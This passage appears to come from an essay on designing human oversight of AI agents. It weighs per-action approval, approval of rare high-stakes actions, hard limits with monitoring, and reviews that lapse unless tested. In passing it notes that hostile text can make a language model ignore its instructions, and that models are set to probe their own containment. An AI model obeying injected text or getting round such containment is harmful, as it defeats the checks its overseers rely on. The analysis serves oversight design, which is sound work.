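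Both companies responded by first limiting what the machine could do, as Citigroup did after its trading error. Neither had people approve each action. OpenAI kept prior approval for a decision that comes up rarely and leaves time to think. For that decision, reviewers examine a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. They will depend on whoever prepares the evidence, as NASA's reviewers did before each launch.

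OpenAI's central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That speed would have been very useful at Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, Knight lost about $6 million every 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order, which took nearly 14 minutes at Citigroup.

A hard limit also needs checking because it can be misconfigured, as Anthropic's sandboxes were. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test its containment. These seeded tests give better evidence than a yearly confirmation that the containment exists.

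These are the companies' own rules for training and testing, and the companies can change them. The rules also don't specify how a customer should supervise an agent that needs the internet to be useful.

### Approving every action

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 10 of which move large sums or delete customer records. If each approval takes 30 seconds, one person would need more than eight hours to approve them all.

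The best argument for requiring human approval of every step is that a named person has agreed to each one. That person can explain a decision to a customer or a court, and the company can discipline or retrain them, none of which makes sense for software. Full approval also suits the first weeks of a new system, when nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

The main objection is that people stop reading or never start, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that requiring approval for every action makes approval reflexive and shifts liability to people "placed in a position to fail". AWS has a commercial interest because it sells tools for running agents, but the experiments support it on this point.

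This makes it less useful to have someone to hold responsible. The EDPS uses researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Blaming a clerk who had 30 seconds for a decision that needed ten minutes gives people a culprit but doesn't fix the cause.

### Approving only rare, high-stakes actions

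If the same clerk approves only the 10 serious actions and spends 10 minutes on each, the work takes 100 minutes. The clerk can look at the account, phone someone and say no. The strongest argument for this design is that a person can fairly be held responsible under those conditions. AWS recommends the design for actions such as changing valuable live data, making payments and sending sensitive information outside the company.

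However, someone has to decide beforehand which actions are serious, and that decision is the design's most likely point of failure. A step that looks harmless may prepare for a harmful one, as in the auditor example. The clerk may also grow less watchful if nearly all of the 10 requests are fine.

AWS wants companies to adjust human oversight of an agent's actions based on experience. A company would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the record showed "sustained alignment" for a type of action, the company could move it from prior approval to later review, and eventually to full autonomy. The company could reverse the change if problems appeared, and some limits would stay for the foreseeable future.

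A clerk who approves every action without checking it agrees with the agent 100% of the time, so careless review would count as evidence that the agent no longer needs reviewing. Recording outcomes helps, but the evidence builds slowly when harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, a company needs to record about 3,000 harmless actions in a row. At 10 actions a day, that takes 300 days, and the developer may well have updated the model by then.

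### Hard limits with monitoring

A hard limit works as fast as the agent does, and as well on the ten-thousandth action as on the first. Even Citigroup's badly set hard blocks stopped far more than its soft ones. AWS argues that such limits must sit outside the agent, because hostile text can make a language model ignore its instructions but can't change permissions that other software enforces.

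Limits stop only the problems somebody anticipated, and only if they are set sensibly, unlike Merrill's. They also can't make exceptions, which is the complaint against Australia's aged care algorithm. Monitoring is supposed to catch what limits miss, but people at both Knight and Citigroup were watching and didn't stop the losses in time.

Responsibility is harder to assign in this design because no one approved the particular action that caused the damage. A company can reduce the problem by naming the person who sets the limits and decides who may lift them. That person makes a few decisions a year and has time to consider each, so it is fairer to blame them than to blame someone who answers prompts all day.

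### Review that lapses unless it works

None of the European or British laws above uses the fourth design, in which a review duty has an end date and continues only if tests show that reviewers catch errors. The closest proposals cover only parts of it. Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well overseers perform, and describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux that institutions publish the results of such tests. Laux also favours fixed terms or rotation for overseers, but this would not put an end date on the review duty itself.

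Testing reviewers with planted errors would stop a company from keeping a ceremonial review going for years. A small test would be enough. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 40, the careful reviewer from the opening example, who catches 90% of errors, would pass about 99% of the time, while the slipping reviewer, who catches 60%, would pass about 0.2% of the time.

The serious objection is that if the review ends when reviewers fail and the agent carries on, a company can save money on reviewers by letting them do badly. The agent should therefore lose permission to take the reviewed actions until the review passes or a tested hard limit replaces it. That makes the design much more demanding. Companies would resist it because a failed review would restrict their agents, though that threat might also give them a reason to keep the review effective.

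It also leaves out the value of being heard, which a catch rate doesn't measure. Uber's drivers wanted someone to hear their side before they lost their income. It may be worth requiring a person who listens, can change the decision and must give reasons for it, even if a machine makes fewer mistakes. A lapse rule suits payments and software changes better than decisions like these.
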